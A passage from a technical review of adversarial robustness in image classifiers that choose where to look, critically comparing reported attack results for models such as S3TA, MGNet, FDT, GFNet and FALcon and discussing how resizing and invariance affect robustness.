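The model gains very little from taking more than four steps. After 1,000 attack steps, the 4-step model is 8.5 percentage points more accurate than the passive network, and the 16-step model is 9.2 points more accurate. In the last column, 16 steps are slightly worse than 4. Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which a model that takes more steps can withstand a longer attack. The 16-step model does keep more accuracy after 1,000 attack steps than the ResNet keeps after 100.

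The 2-step model is 4.5 points ahead of the ResNet even though half of its queries don't depend on the image. Zoran and colleagues credit the attention bottleneck, which passes everything the model uses through a few weighted sums. But they changed the ResNet inside S3TA to produce a 28 by 28 map instead of the usual 7 by 7, so its last layers work on sixteen times as many positions. They don't say whether the passive ResNet had the same change. If it didn't, some of the gain could come from finer features and extra computation. They also didn't test S3TA with fixed or random queries, which would have shown whether choosing where to look matters.

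Training with 30 PGD steps per update instead of 10 made all the models more robust. After 1,000 steps of the targeted attack, the 16-step S3TA classified 46.11% of images correctly and the ResNet 36.18%. DENOISE, a network that filters noise out of its features and had the best published results at the time, reached 43.39%.

### Other attacks on S3TA

S3TA's advantage is smaller when any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. Under an untargeted attack with 200 PGD steps at 16/255, S3TA kept 9.8% accuracy, DENOISE 7.5% and the ResNet 6.3%. At 4/255, S3TA kept 46.75% and the ResNet 39.7%. LLR, a method that trains a network so that its loss is nearly linear around each image, reached 47.0% at that budget without sequential attention.

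Zoran and colleagues also ran the targeted attack for longer, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps made no difference to the S3TA trained with 30 steps. Restarting from 100 random points lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point. They then replaced PGD's signed steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel. After 250 steps with Adam, the model's accuracy was 36.83%, compared with 46.65% after 250 ordinary PGD steps, so the longer PGD runs had probably not found the strongest attack.

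Their warning that PGD may not suit sequential models was therefore reasonable, although changing the optimiser lowered the other models' scores just as much. DENOISE fell to 32.99% and the ResNet to 26.38%, so S3TA still did best. An attack may stop improving while it is still far weaker than the strongest one available.

The gradient-free check provides less evidence because SPSA was a weak attack in this setting. On 1,000 images, it reached its target class only about 2% of the time, even against the passive ResNet, which PGD fools easily.

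### Drawing attention to the background

One attack was designed to make S3TA classify a picture as "bloodhound". Zoran and colleagues plotted the attention weights of each of the four queries over the 16 steps. Some queries stayed on the main object, but others moved to a group of branches in the background. On close inspection, the perturbed branches looked slightly like a bloodhound, and the attack relied in large part on the model's attention to them.

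Suppose, for example, that 10 of the 784 positions cover the fox's head and score 5 for a certain query, while all the others score 0. The head then receives about 66% of the weight. If the attacker raises the scores of 10 background positions to 5 without changing the features on the fox, the head's share falls to about 40% and those positions get another 40%, so much of the evidence now comes from the background.

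PGD can find this by itself because the weights change smoothly. Raising the background scores from 0 to 1 increases their share from 0.4% to 1.2%, so the gradient points in the right direction from the start. With hard attention, the same change would have no effect until the background scored highest. The tests of S3TA therefore include attacks that redirect the model, which many tests of hard-attention models leave out.

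Some of the perturbations looked like objects. When the attacker wanted a wallet classified as a beaver, the perturbed picture contained a recognisable beaver's head, while the one for the passive ResNet did not. The researchers suggest that because attention collects information from large areas, the gradients spread across the picture and form coherent shapes. But many attacks on the fully trained model produced no visible shape, and such shapes were more common halfway through training. Zoran and colleagues show examples but don't count how often an attack works by distraction, so it isn't clear how important distraction is.

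### A hard policy on top of a passive network

*Saccader* comes closest to a controlled comparison of hard attention. Its model takes BagNet-77-lowD, a passive network that classifies from 77-by-77-pixel patches, and adds a learned policy that selects a few of these patches. Under the PGD attack described earlier, BagNet kept 5.5% accuracy and Saccader kept almost none. The learned policy did not improve robustness and may have slightly reduced it.

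Saccader's policy worked well on clean images. When every method covered the same share of the image, Saccader was more accurate than a random policy, a policy that picked the patches with the highest logits, and the older glimpse model DRAM. Blacking out the patches Saccader chose also hurt an ordinary ResNet more than blacking out those chosen by the other policies. So Saccader finds the places where the evidence for the label is concentrated, which are also sensible places for an attacker to put an adversarial patch.

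### Log-polar glimpses at random points near the target

Kiritani and Ono's model, RAM-LPM, takes log-polar glimpses of an image. An image network processes each glimpse, and a recurrent network combines ten of them. The first fixation point is drawn at random from within the central quarter of the image's width and height. Later points are also drawn at random, guided by a "where" pathway trained with REINFORCE. The model had no adversarial training.

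Kiritani and Ono reported how often their attack fooled the model on images it had classified correctly. The results at 2/255 below are shares of all 1,000 test images, which is how most other papers count.

| Image size | Clean | After 300 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Original size | 55.9% | 29.0% |

At 224 by 224 pixels, RAM-LPM is about as robust as the passive BagNet, which faced nearly the same attack. The researchers copied the attack settings from *Saccader* but used a smaller step size.

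The 29% at the original size is more interesting, because an L∞ attacker can normally do more damage when there are more pixels to change. One possible reason is that the model reads interpolated values at separate points, which in a large photograph are many pixels apart far from the fixation point, so a glimpse misses most of the pixels there. The model also draws new fixation points on each run, so a perturbation computed for one set of sampled pixels may miss the next set. If this is the cause, averaging gradients over many runs, as EOT does, should remove much of the apparent robustness. The attack also left out the "where" pathway, so it did not optimize the perturbation to move the glimpses.

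RAM-LPM can also run several times on the same image and average the logits. With 20 runs, its accuracy on clean images rises to 64.8%. Kiritani and Ono attacked only the single-run version, so their results don't show whether averaging over different fixation paths would help against attacks.

### Four glimpses with a trainable crop

In *Multi-Glimpse Network*, Tan, Dong and Ma (2021) built MGNet, a glimpse model whose policy can learn from ordinary gradients. It takes four glimpses of 96 by 96 pixels from a 224 by 224 image. The first is the whole image at reduced size. For each of the other three, a small network chooses a square between one-fifth and one-half the width of the image, and the model resizes it to 96 by 96. The model interpolates between pixels, so gradients can pass through the choice of square.

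The same encoder processes each of the four glimpses. An attention layer then compares their features and combines them into a weighted sum, which the model uses to make a prediction and choose the next square. It has a prediction after each glimpse, so it could stop early.

Tan and colleagues compared MGNet with passive networks that had the same encoder and training, which used no adversarial examples. On 100 classes of ImageNet with a ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 84.22% for MGNet and 82.56% for the passive network. They then ran PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255.

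| Attack steps | Passive ResNet-50 | MGNet |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.6% | 44.2% |
| 20 | 0.96% | – |
| 300 | – | 10.86% |

MGNet's impressive four-step result comes from a very weak attack. With this step size, a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all four steps. With 300 steps, MGNet loses three quarters of its remaining accuracy. It is still clearly ahead of the passive network, which drops below 1% much sooner. But the slow decline could also mean that PGD has trouble with this model, and the paper includes no random restarts or gradient-free attacks to check this.

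During training, the gradients through the policy grew out of control, so Tan and colleagues multiplied them by a factor s of 0.01 or 0.02, which doesn't change the glimpses. They don't say whether they removed this factor when they attacked the model, which raises a further doubt.

If they kept it, the attack could in principle take the policy into account but would give it almost no weight. For example, suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss by 0.3 per unit by changing the contents of the glimpse and lowers it by 2.0 per unit by moving the glimpse. The total is −1.7, so the attacker should darken the pixel. With s = 0.01, the calculated total is 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.28, so PGD brightens it instead. The effect of moving the second glimpse in order to move the third is multiplied by s twice, so its weight falls to 0.0001. An attacker can avoid this by setting s to 1, perhaps with some other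 way of controlling very large gradients.

The model also adds each square's position to the features but blocks all gradients through that connection. An attack that uses the training code unchanged would also miss the position's effect on the features.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the robustness may come from combining glimpses as an ensemble. They didn't test four random or fixed squares, so choosing the squares may have added nothing. Some of the gain could also come from shrinking the image. They report results for the first glimpse alone on common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, but not under attack. With a ResNet-18, the passive network classified 46.21% of the corrupted images correctly. MGNet reached 50.56% with the shrunken image alone, 52.77% with two glimpses and 53.23% with three. Well over half of the improvement came before the policy had chosen anything, though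 the proportion could be quite different for adversarial perturbations.

### Choosing tokens inside a transformer

More recent work has moved the choice inside the network. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) describe the Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT), a modified version of DeiT, the transformer that AdaptiveNN also uses. DeiT divides the image into small squares and represents each as a token, a list of numbers that the network updates in a series of blocks.

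FDT changes each block in two ways. A foveation module first adds information to every token from its surroundings, at three scales. A fixation module then computes two scores for each token and selects the token if the first score is higher. Only the selected tokens pass through the block's main computation. The others go unchanged to the next block, where the model can still select them. Training includes a penalty that keeps the share of selected tokens close to a chosen value, such as half.

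FDT receives the whole image and makes its choices in a single pass, so it isn't a glimpse model in the usual sense. "Foveation" is also a rather loose term for it because, as Akkaya and colleagues point out, all positions are treated the same way, and detail doesn't decrease away from a fixation point. FDT is a test of whether a network becomes more robust by ignoring some of the features it could have processed.

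The paper's headline result is a 27% relative improvement over DeiT under adversarial attack, without adversarial training. Average accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 26.3% to 33.3%, or seven percentage points. That average covers thirteen tests, one of which is ordinary random noise. Without the noise test, the average rises from 22.3% to 29.7%, a larger relative gain of 33%.

The bigger problem is that the average mixes strong attacks with very weak ones. The Carlini–Wagner attack left even the undefended DeiT with 67.4% accuracy. A test labelled EOT-PGD took a single step of 2/255 from a random starting point within a budget of 8/255, so its perturbation was still mostly noise. The table below lists some of the tests separately, all with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

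| Test | DeiT-S | FDT, all tokens | FDT, half of tokens | FDT, a fifth of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80.9% | 84.5% | 81.9% | 75.4% |
| Average of all thirteen tests | 26.3% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 45.9% |
| One step (FFGSM) | 21.9% | 34.7% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
| Ten steps (BIM) | 6.5% | 11.8% | 17.9% | 41.5% |
| Ten steps (APGD) | 8.9% | 7.1% | 15.2% | 46.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 0.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 16.6% |

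The version that processes all tokens, without selecting any, averages only 0.8 points less than the version that selects half. Most of the reported gain therefore doesn't depend on choosing where to look. It seems to come from the foveation module, which helps mainly against single-step attacks. Selecting tokens helps against attacks with more steps, but the most effective attack at this budget still reduced the half-token version's accuracy to 3.1%.

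Selecting only a fifth of the tokens appears to help much more, though it lowers clean accuracy somewhat. But a single attack step reduced accuracy to 32.0%, while ten steps of BIM, a basic form of PGD, reduced it only to 41.5%, which is a familiar warning sign. On DeiT, ten steps worked much better than one. Adding momentum, which averages the direction over past steps, brought the token-selecting model's accuracy down to 16.6%. The gradient may change abruptly whenever the selection changes, and averaging would make the attack less sensitive to that. APGD may have had a separate problem, because it also did much worse than BIM on a smaller, unmodified DeiT.

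These difficulties are not surprising, because the attacks weren't adaptive. Akkaya and colleagues attacked the model as it runs after training, when it makes each selection by just comparing two scores, so in every block the attacks had no gradient for changing which tokens the model selects.

An attacker could fill this gap with Gumbel-softmax, the smooth approximation to a choice between options that the designers used to train the fixation module. The attacker could use this approximation in a BPDA attack, or target the selection scores directly. Until someone tries such attacks, the 16.6% is only an upper limit on how robust the fifth-token version is, and the true figure is probably well below it.

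### Vision-language models that crop while reasoning

Some vision-language models now use visual chain-of-thought (Visual CoT), in which they edit an image as part of their reasoning, for example by cropping a region and examining it more closely. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), a systematic robustness study, found that this makes answers more accurate but also more sensitive to visual perturbations. Adding Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects from a text description, improved robustness without retraining the models. Extra looks may therefore not make these models safer, though this finding doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by deliberately steering the crops.

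### The systems side by side

For each image classifier, the table gives the reported attack that left it with the lowest accuracy at the stated budget. The accuracies aren't comparable between rows because the datasets and budgets differ.

| System | Policy | Aggregation | Training | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Did the attack follow the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3TA, 16 steps | Soft attention, queries from a recurrent state | Recurrent state | Adversarial | Untargeted PGD, 200 steps, 16/255 | 9.8% (passive: 6.3%) | Yes |
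| RAM-LPM, 224 by 224 images | Learned, with random draws | Recurrent state | Ordinary | PGD, 300 steps, 2/255 | 6.2% (no passive model tested) | No |
| MGNet, ResNet-50 | Learned, differentiable squares | Attention over glimpse features | Ordinary | PGD, 300 steps, 4/255 | 10.86% (passive: 0.96% after 20 steps) | Unclear, possibly at 1% strength |
| FDT, half of tokens | Learned yes-or-no choice for each token | Transformer blocks | Ordinary | MI-FGSM, 10 steps, 8/255 | 3.1% (passive: 0.9%) | No |

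## Do attacks built on ordinary classifiers still work on glimpse models?

In a transfer attack on a glimpse model, the attacker usually computes the perturbation on a passive network, called the surrogate, so the attack doesn't account for where the target looks. The main study of this case is *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* by Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, a 2024 preprint revised and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in 2025. They tested GFNet and FALcon, two glimpse models not designed for security, and both kept far more accuracy than a passive network in the main experiment. But much of that advantage may come from shrinking the image, and FALcon bases its answer on a single crop.

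### How GFNet and FALcon look at an image

GFNet, short for Glance and Focus Network, first shrinks the 224 by 224 pixel image to 96 by 96. An encoder processes this small copy, and the model makes a first prediction. A policy network then picks a fixation point, and GFNet takes a 96 by 96 crop around it from the original image. A second encoder processes the crop, and a recurrent classifier combines the result with information from earlier steps. The version tested here takes three crops after the first prediction.

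GFNet's designers trained the policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each fixation by how much it raised the probability of the true label. The model normally stops once it is confident enough, but Mukherjee and colleagues switched this rule off, so every image received all four steps. The crops keep the original pixels, so GFNet shrinks the perturbation only in its glance.

*Exploring Foveation and Saccade for Improved Weakly-Supervised Localization* (Ibrayev, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALcon, a model that draws a box around an object after training on images that have a class label but no box. FALcon works through a grid of preset starting points, 20 of them in the preprint's diagram. At each point it takes a small crop and runs a localiser, a network with five outputs. Four outputs control whether the left, right, top and bottom edges of the crop move outwards by a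 fixed number of pixels. The fifth controls whether the model abandons this point and switches to the next. The box is finished when the localiser signals neither an expansion nor a switch.

Ibrayev and colleagues trained the localiser using reference boxes from an existing localisation method. An edge of the crop should move outward if the larger crop would still fit inside the reference box. Suppose that box runs from 40 to 160 pixels across the fox picture, the crop runs from 80 to 120, and each move is 20 pixels. Both edges should then move twice and stop. The researchers placed the starting point outside the box for half of the training images to teach the localiser when to switch.

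Several starting points can lead to boxes around the same object. FALcon ranks the boxes by confidence and removes any that overlap too much with a higher-ranked one, which is called non-maximum suppression. In the robustness tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only the top box. FALcon can also give different results from different starting points, as it does on the drawing that people see as either a duck or a rabbit.

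### The transfer test

Mukherjee and colleagues attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with an L∞ budget of 8/255, using ten steps of 2/255. They computed the attacks on a surrogate model, either ResNet-34 or ResNet-50. Besides PGD, they used three attacks designed to transfer better. MIM adds momentum, VMI also uses gradients from nearby images, and P-IFGSM spreads each step over small patches of pixels. The table gives accuracy on the images attacked using ResNet-34.

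| Target | Clean | PGD | MIM | VMI | P-IFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 31.46% | 20.20% | 11.61% | 31.62% |
| FALcon | 72.97% | 49.83% | 37.01% | 29.40% | 40.46% |
| GFNet | 75.88% | 57.82% | 48.60% | 41.17% | 46.93% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 47.91% | 47.63% | 47.37% | 47.16% | 46.94% |

The preprint describes the active models as two to three times more robust than the passive one, but the ratios here range from 1.3 (FALcon under P-IFGSM) to 3.5 (GFNet under VMI). Under PGD they are 1.6 and 1.8. The active models lead by 9 to 30 percentage points.

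The adversarially trained network starts out much less accurate than GFNet but loses less than one point of accuracy to any of the attacks, while GFNet loses between 18 and 35. GFNet is still more accurate under PGD because it starts with much higher accuracy.

When the surrogate was a ResNet-50, the passive model's accuracy fell to 0% under all four attacks, while GFNet kept 51.85% and FALcon 31.73% under PGD. This gap is not a fair measure of the glimpse models' advantage, because the surrogate was the passive model itself. The passive model faced a white-box attack, while the glimpse models faced a transfer attack. Uneven comparisons are a wider problem in this field. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), which reviews hundreds of papers on transfer attacks, lists practices that can make comparisons unfair and proposes a common benchmark.

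FALcon's classifier had no further training on small crops, so it is probably the same off-the-shelf ResNet-50 that the attacker used. If so, the attacker had the right network but not the view that FALcon classified, and cropping alone brought accuracy back from zero to 31.73%. Luo and colleagues had found the same effect in 2015. (The preprint's main table gives FALcon's accuracy as 37.54%, but an appendix shows that this figure comes from a more lenient scoring method, described below.)

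Changing the surrogate to DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, made little difference to the ranking, but using transformers made more. For the transformer surrogates, Mukherjee and colleagues used token gradient regularization, an attack that removes extreme gradient values while it searches, and tested it on 1,000 images.

| Target | Clean | From ViT | From CaiT | From PiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
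| Passive ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 32.0% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| FALcon | 85.4% | 21.0% | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| GFNet | 89.5% | 35.0% | 22.5% | 15.8% |

GFNet's lead shrinks to between 3 and 9 points, and FALcon is 11 points worse than the passive network when the surrogate is ViT. The researchers call FALcon's relative drop comparable to ResNet-50's in that case, but FALcon lost 75% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 lost 66%. Focal Net, a passive network with no adversarial training, kept 35.6%, slightly more than GFNet. The exact figures from this test may not be reliable, because the researchers describe the sample as random, yet ResNet-50 gets 93.1% of these images right, against 76.15% of the full set. Still, the results suggest that the large gains in the main test depend partly on the choice of surrogate.

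### How much of the gain is resizing?

Shrinking an image, like blurring it, averages the perturbation across neighboring pixels. When an image is shrunk from 224 to 96 pixels on a side, each new pixel covers about 5.4 old ones. If the perturbation shifted each old pixel up or down at random by 8/255, the average shift would typically be (8/√5.4)/255, or about 3.4/255. At 128 pixels, with about three old pixels to each new one, it would be about 4.6/255. Real perturbations aren't random, so these figures are only a guide. But any classifier that shrinks its input might gain some protection this way, whether or not it chooses where to look.

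Mukherjee and colleagues tested this. They shrank the attacked images and gave them to the passive ResNet-50, then compared it with two versions of GFNet, one using 96-pixel glimpses and the other 128-pixel glimpses. They also tried shrinking the clean images before computing the perturbation, so that no later resizing could weaken it. All the attacks in the table are PGD.

| Images | Passive, 96 | GFNet, 96 | Passive, 128 | GFNet, 128 |
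|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.42% | 75.88% | 64.42% | 76.70% |
| Attacked on ResNet-34, then shrunk | 46.03% | 57.82% | 54.10% | 55.46% |
| Attacked on ResNet-50, then shrunk | 46.00% | 51.85% | 51.41% | 45.98% |
| Shrunk, then attacked on ResNet-34 | 13.24% | 34.40% | 19.64% | 36.24% |
| Shrunk, then attacked on ResNet-50 | 0.30% | 17.96% | 0.13% | 12.12% |

Shrinking the images makes the passive network much more accurate under attack. On images attacked using ResNet-34 as the surrogate, its accuracy rises from 31.46% at full size to 46.03% at 96 pixels and 54.10% at 128. On images attacked using the passive network itself, it rises from 0% at full size to 51.41% at 128 pixels. GFNet's lead with the ResNet-34 surrogate falls from 26 points at full size to 12 at 96 pixels and about one at 128. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the passive network beats GFNet by more than five points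 at 128 pixels. Under MIM, the passive network is ahead at 128 pixels with either surrogate.

Even so, this control probably understates what resizing can do. The passive ResNet-50 was trained on full-size images, and it classifies only 52.42% of clean images correctly at 96 pixels. Its accuracy falls by just six points on the images attacked through ResNet-34, while GFNet's falls by 18. A passive network trained on small images might start near GFNet's clean accuracy and also lose only six points. It might lose more, though, because the images a network still recognises at an unfamiliar size are presumably the easy ones, which are harder to attack.

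A comparison with a passive network trained at 96 pixels is missing, but GFNet's first prediction is very close to one because it uses only the glance, before any crops. Accuracy on the attacked images after each of the four steps would have shown directly how much the crops add, but the preprint gives accuracy only for the last step. In MGNet, which also starts with a shrunken copy of the image, over half of the improvement on corrupted images came from that copy.

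The strongest evidence for GFNet is in the last two rows of the table. When the attacker works on the shrunken image, resizing no longer protects the passive network. Its accuracy drops to 13.24% at 96 pixels with the ResNet-34 surrogate, while GFNet's is 34.40%. GFNet also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy, 45% against 25%. Its lead must therefore come partly from something other than resizing weakening the perturbation.

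GFNet's resistance may not come from combining several fixations. The surrogate and the passive target are both ResNets trained on full-size pictures, so they probably make similar mistakes at 96 pixels. GFNet's encoders were trained at that size and may share fewer of the surrogate's weaknesses. The preprint also doesn't report whether the researchers enlarged the images before GFNet took its glimpses. If they didn't, a 96-pixel crop would cover the whole image and GFNet would have nowhere else to look. The preprint doesn't give GFNet's accuracy on clean images that have lost this much detail either, so part of the fall from 57.82% to 34.40% may come from the lost detail rather than the attack.

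Training on crops could also make a network harder to fool even if it takes only one view. *From Clutter to Clarity* describes FocL, which trains classifiers on crops around the labelled object, with each crop's centre shifted slightly at random. The average L2 change that PGD needed to alter a prediction rose by 61%, which the researchers attribute to the network relying less on misleading cues outside the object. That figure covers only training images and doesn't measure how much accuracy the network would keep at a fixed attack budget. Still, GFNet's second encoder also learned from crops, so a fair control would need a passive network with similar training.

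### Starting points that survive the attack

With FALcon, the researchers could examine an attack one starting point at a time. For each picture, they mapped all the starting points and marked those from which the localiser found an object. They coloured a marked point green if the box found from it was classified correctly and magenta if it was not. After an attack computed on ResNet-34, fewer points led to an object and fewer were green, but several green points remained in the examples. In one picture, a magenta point appeared far from the object, where the clean version had none.

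Mukherjee and colleagues take this as evidence that a perturbation affects some parts of an image more than others, so a model with many starting points can avoid the damage. They also measured precision, the share of object-finding points that give the right label, on 1,000 images. It fell as the attacks got stronger but stayed fairly high. However, precision doesn't count the points that stop finding the object after an attack. If 12 points find the fox in a clean picture and 9 of them give the right label, precision is 75%. It is still 75% if only 4 points find the fox after the attack and 3 of them give the right label.

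A surviving green point helps only if the model uses it, and FALcon uses only the most confident box. FALcon's accuracy in the transfer test is therefore the accuracy of one well-chosen crop. In this respect, FALcon is much closer to Luo and colleagues' object crops than to a model that combines its views by averaging or voting.

The lenient scoring in the appendix puts an upper limit on what a majority vote among the boxes left after non-maximum suppression could achieve. It counts an image as correct if any of these boxes gives the right label. A vote would usually do worse, because it has to choose one of their labels and may choose a wrong one. On images attacked using ResNet-34 as the surrogate, lenient scoring raises FALcon's accuracy under PGD from 49.83% to 53.76%, and the gain is about four points for the other attacks too. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the gain is at most about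 six points. A vote that included the overlapping boxes that suppression removes might do a little better, but the researchers didn't try one.

One of their examples casts doubt on the idea that FALcon succeeds by avoiding the damage. They covered different parts of an attacked picture of a tench, a kind of fish, to find which areas mattered most to the passive ResNet-50. The most important area was the fish's body in the clean picture but somewhere else in the attacked one, which the network misclassified. FALcon classified the attacked picture correctly even though its final box contained this second area. The researchers suggest that starting near the fish's head, where the features are clearer, had "primed" FALcon.

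FALcon's design makes it unlikely that the starting point helps the model avoid the damaged area. The classifier receives only the final crop, so the starting point can affect the answer only by changing the shape of the box. If the box includes the damaged area, the model hasn't avoided it. The paper's other explanation, that shrinking the region weakened the perturbation, fits better.

### Hard photographs with no attacker

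In the TMLR version, Mukherjee and colleagues state the benefit more cautiously, as a 2 to 21% increase in accuracy under transfer attacks. They also describe both models in terms of two pathways in the human brain, one for locating objects and one for identifying them. FALcon's localiser and classifier fit this division well.

The revision also adds tests with no adversarial perturbation. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are unusually hard to classify, predictions from several fixation points did 1.5 to 2 times as well as passive networks, for both convolutional networks and transformers. This can be a small gain if the baseline is low. Going from 4% to 8%, for example, doubles the accuracy but still leaves 92% of the images wrong. If an image counts as correct when any one of the predictions is right, as in the preprint's lenient scoring, some of the gain also comes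 from having more guesses.

A gain on ImageNet-A, whatever its size, is evidence about clutter and unusual viewpoints. Looking closely at the right region may well help when the object is small or the background is typical of a different object. But nobody has altered those photographs to defeat the model, so the gain is only weak evidence about how it would handle an attacker who did. The remaining new test uses pictures with a distorted object in the foreground. The researchers found that the active models' predictions on these pictures were more stable and their mistakes less drastic, but the comparison was qualitative.

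### Why test only with transfer attacks?

Mukherjee and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the details of the network. They say they chose this assumption because they wanted to measure what they call inherent robustness, meaning the robustness of a method that nobody has tailored to resist attacks. They also say they aren't proposing a defence.

The reason doesn't quite support the choice. Whether a model was built as a defence is separate from whether the attacker knows the model, and a white-box attack on an unmodified GFNet would measure its inherent robustness just as well. The passive ResNet-50 wasn't built as a defence either, yet it faced a white-box attack whenever it served as its own surrogate.

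The test shows that perturbations made for common convolutional networks lose much of their effect against these two models. This helps the defender if the attacker is reusing old perturbations or doesn't know that the target takes glimpses. It helps less if the attacker can guess what the target is. Ibrayev and colleagues published FALcon's code, so an attacker who suspects that a system uses it could develop an attack on a copy.

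An attacker doesn't need to know the exact model to do better than the main test, and could still use an ordinary ResNet as the surrogate. None of the test's four attacks resizes the picture while searching for a perturbation. Random resizing, shifting and scaling are standard ways to make perturbations transfer, and *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed Frequency Inputs* counts such transformations among the most effective. As with EOT, they make the search favour perturbations that survive these changes. Against GFNet, this would prepare perturbations for the shrinking in the glance and could also prepare them for crops in different places.

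The accuracies in the transfer test are therefore upper limits, and accuracy under a direct attack could be much lower. Vuyyuru and colleagues' retinal model did far worse against perturbations computed on the model itself than against transferred ones. Saccader, which like GFNet learns where to look, kept almost no accuracy under white-box PGD with a quarter of the perturbation budget used here. The preprint ends with the hope that others will develop white-box attacks designed for active vision models. For GFNet and FALcon, such attacks would be far more informative than another surrogate.

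## Does being insensitive to where the model looks make it safer?

A classifier is invariant to position if its answer stays the same when the object moves within the image or the fixation point moves across the object. It is invariant to scale if resizing the object doesn't change its answer. Full invariance would remove one weakness of glimpse models, because an attacker would gain nothing by redirecting the glimpses. But a perturbation that fooled a fully invariant model at one fixation point would also fool it at all the others.

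### How pooling produces invariance

*Computational role of eccentricity dependent cortical magnification* (Poggio, Mutch and Isik, 2014) describes how the visual system might compute an invariant response. It stores a small pattern, called a template, along with shifted and enlarged copies of it. It compares the image with every copy and pools the results, for instance by adding them up. If the object moves, a different copy matches it, but the total stays the same as long as the object remains within the range of the stored copies.

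Averaging over fixation points works in a similar way. If a model fixates every pixel in turn and the image wraps around at its edges, shifting the image only changes the order of the glimpses, so their average stays the same. A model with only four or five fixation points gets new glimpses from the shifted image, so its average may change. A learned policy can also produce invariance by following the object. If the fox moves 20 pixels to the right and the fixation point moves with it, the crop stays the same.

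In Poggio and colleagues' theory, the eye tolerates only limited shifts in an object's position, and the limit is tighter for finer details. They estimate that one fixation covers about 26 minutes of arc (a little under half a degree) at the finest resolution and about six degrees at the coarsest. Someone who learns an object from a single fixation may therefore need several to recognise it later. Tolerance to changes in scale is broader, which suits an animal that can correct a shift by moving its eyes but has to move its whole body to change an object's apparent size. Poggio and colleagues value invariance because it helps a system learn from fewer examples, which is a separate matter from resisting attacks.

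Models can also be invariant to changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) altered images in ways meant to change the label a person would give, and found that networks trained to resist perturbations did worse on them than an undefended network. On 100 such images, one network with certified robustness agreed with 96% of the original labels but only 63% of the labels people gave the altered images. Invariance to position is different, because moving a fox within an image doesn't change its label.

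### Answers that change between fixations

Trained networks are only roughly invariant to shifts. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) report that two vision transformers gave two shifted copies of an ImageNet picture the same label 78% and 84% of the time. Two ResNets did so 87% and 88% of the time.

Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, revealed pictures to a classifier one region at a time. They used DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, whose attention map shows how much weight each small square of the picture has in the network's output. They passed the whole picture through DINO, found the square with the most attention, and revealed a block around it, 48 or 80 pixels wide. They then excluded that block and moved on to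 the remaining square with the most attention. After each of ten steps, DINO and a simple classification layer labelled the picture from all the regions revealed so far.

Accuracy rose faster than with random regions, although random regions usually revealed more of the image. The model recovered most of its full-image accuracy from less than half the pixels. However, some predictions went from right to wrong as the model received more regions, and a substantial proportion of these later became right again. Most changes came in the first few steps, but they continued throughout the sequence. Because the regions accumulate, the changes reflect extra information as well as a change of position.

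Dallain and colleagues also found that the share of images the model classified correctly at least once in the ten steps was higher than its accuracy on full images. But this share isn't an achievable accuracy, because picking the correct step requires the true label. A program that guessed at random among ten classes would be right at least once in ten tries on 65% of images. When the model got an image right only during the sequence, it was usually right at just a few steps, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference.

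The researchers acknowledge that the result may partly be noise, and that a real system would need a rule for when to stop. Confidence may not be enough for such a rule, because on average it kept rising after the first correct answer, so the model was often right before it was most confident.

The study doesn't include adversarial attacks. The attention map comes from a pass over the whole picture, so an attacker could try to change both which regions the model receives and what they contain.

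### One dot in a grey image

Greater invariance would make these answers steadier, but it can also make a model easier to attack. Singla and colleagues show this with a simple task. Each image has d pixels, all grey (0) except one, which is white (+1) in the first class and black (−1) in the second.

A linear classifier that knows the dot's position can put all its weight on that pixel. The white dot then scores +1, and the attacker has to lower the pixel by 1, an L2 change of 1, to bring the score to zero.

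A classifier that averages over all positions gives every pixel the same weight, 1/d. The white dot now scores only 1/d, and the attacker can cancel this by lowering every pixel by 1/d. The L2 size of the change is

√( d · (1/d)² ) = 1/√d

This is 0.1 for d = 100 and 1/224, or about 0.0045, for a 224 by 224 pixel image. The loss is even greater under an L∞ budget, which falls from 1 to 1/d.

Singla and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can't do better if it has to recognise the dot in every position. With unequal weights, the score depends on where the dot is, and the worst position limits the margin. With equal weights, the classifier can use only the overall brightness of the image. (They give the margins as 2 and 2/√d because they measure the gap between the two classes, which is twice the distance to the boundary.)

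They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide convolutional network that averages over positions learns this brightness rule from the two images. A fully connected network, which has separate weights for each position, learns where the dot is. When they trained ordinary networks on the same two images, the changes needed to fool these networks were close to the predicted 1/√d and 1.

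The same dilution can affect glimpses. Suppose K views don't overlap. One has margin m in favour of the right class, the others have a margin of zero, and each view's gradient has L2 norm G. Averaging divides the margin by K. It divides the norm of the gradient by only √K, because the views cover different pixels. The L2 budget that the attacker needs is therefore

(m/K) / (G/√K) = m / (G√K)

This budget is √K times smaller than the one needed to attack the informative view alone. The dot is the special case in which every pixel is a separate view.

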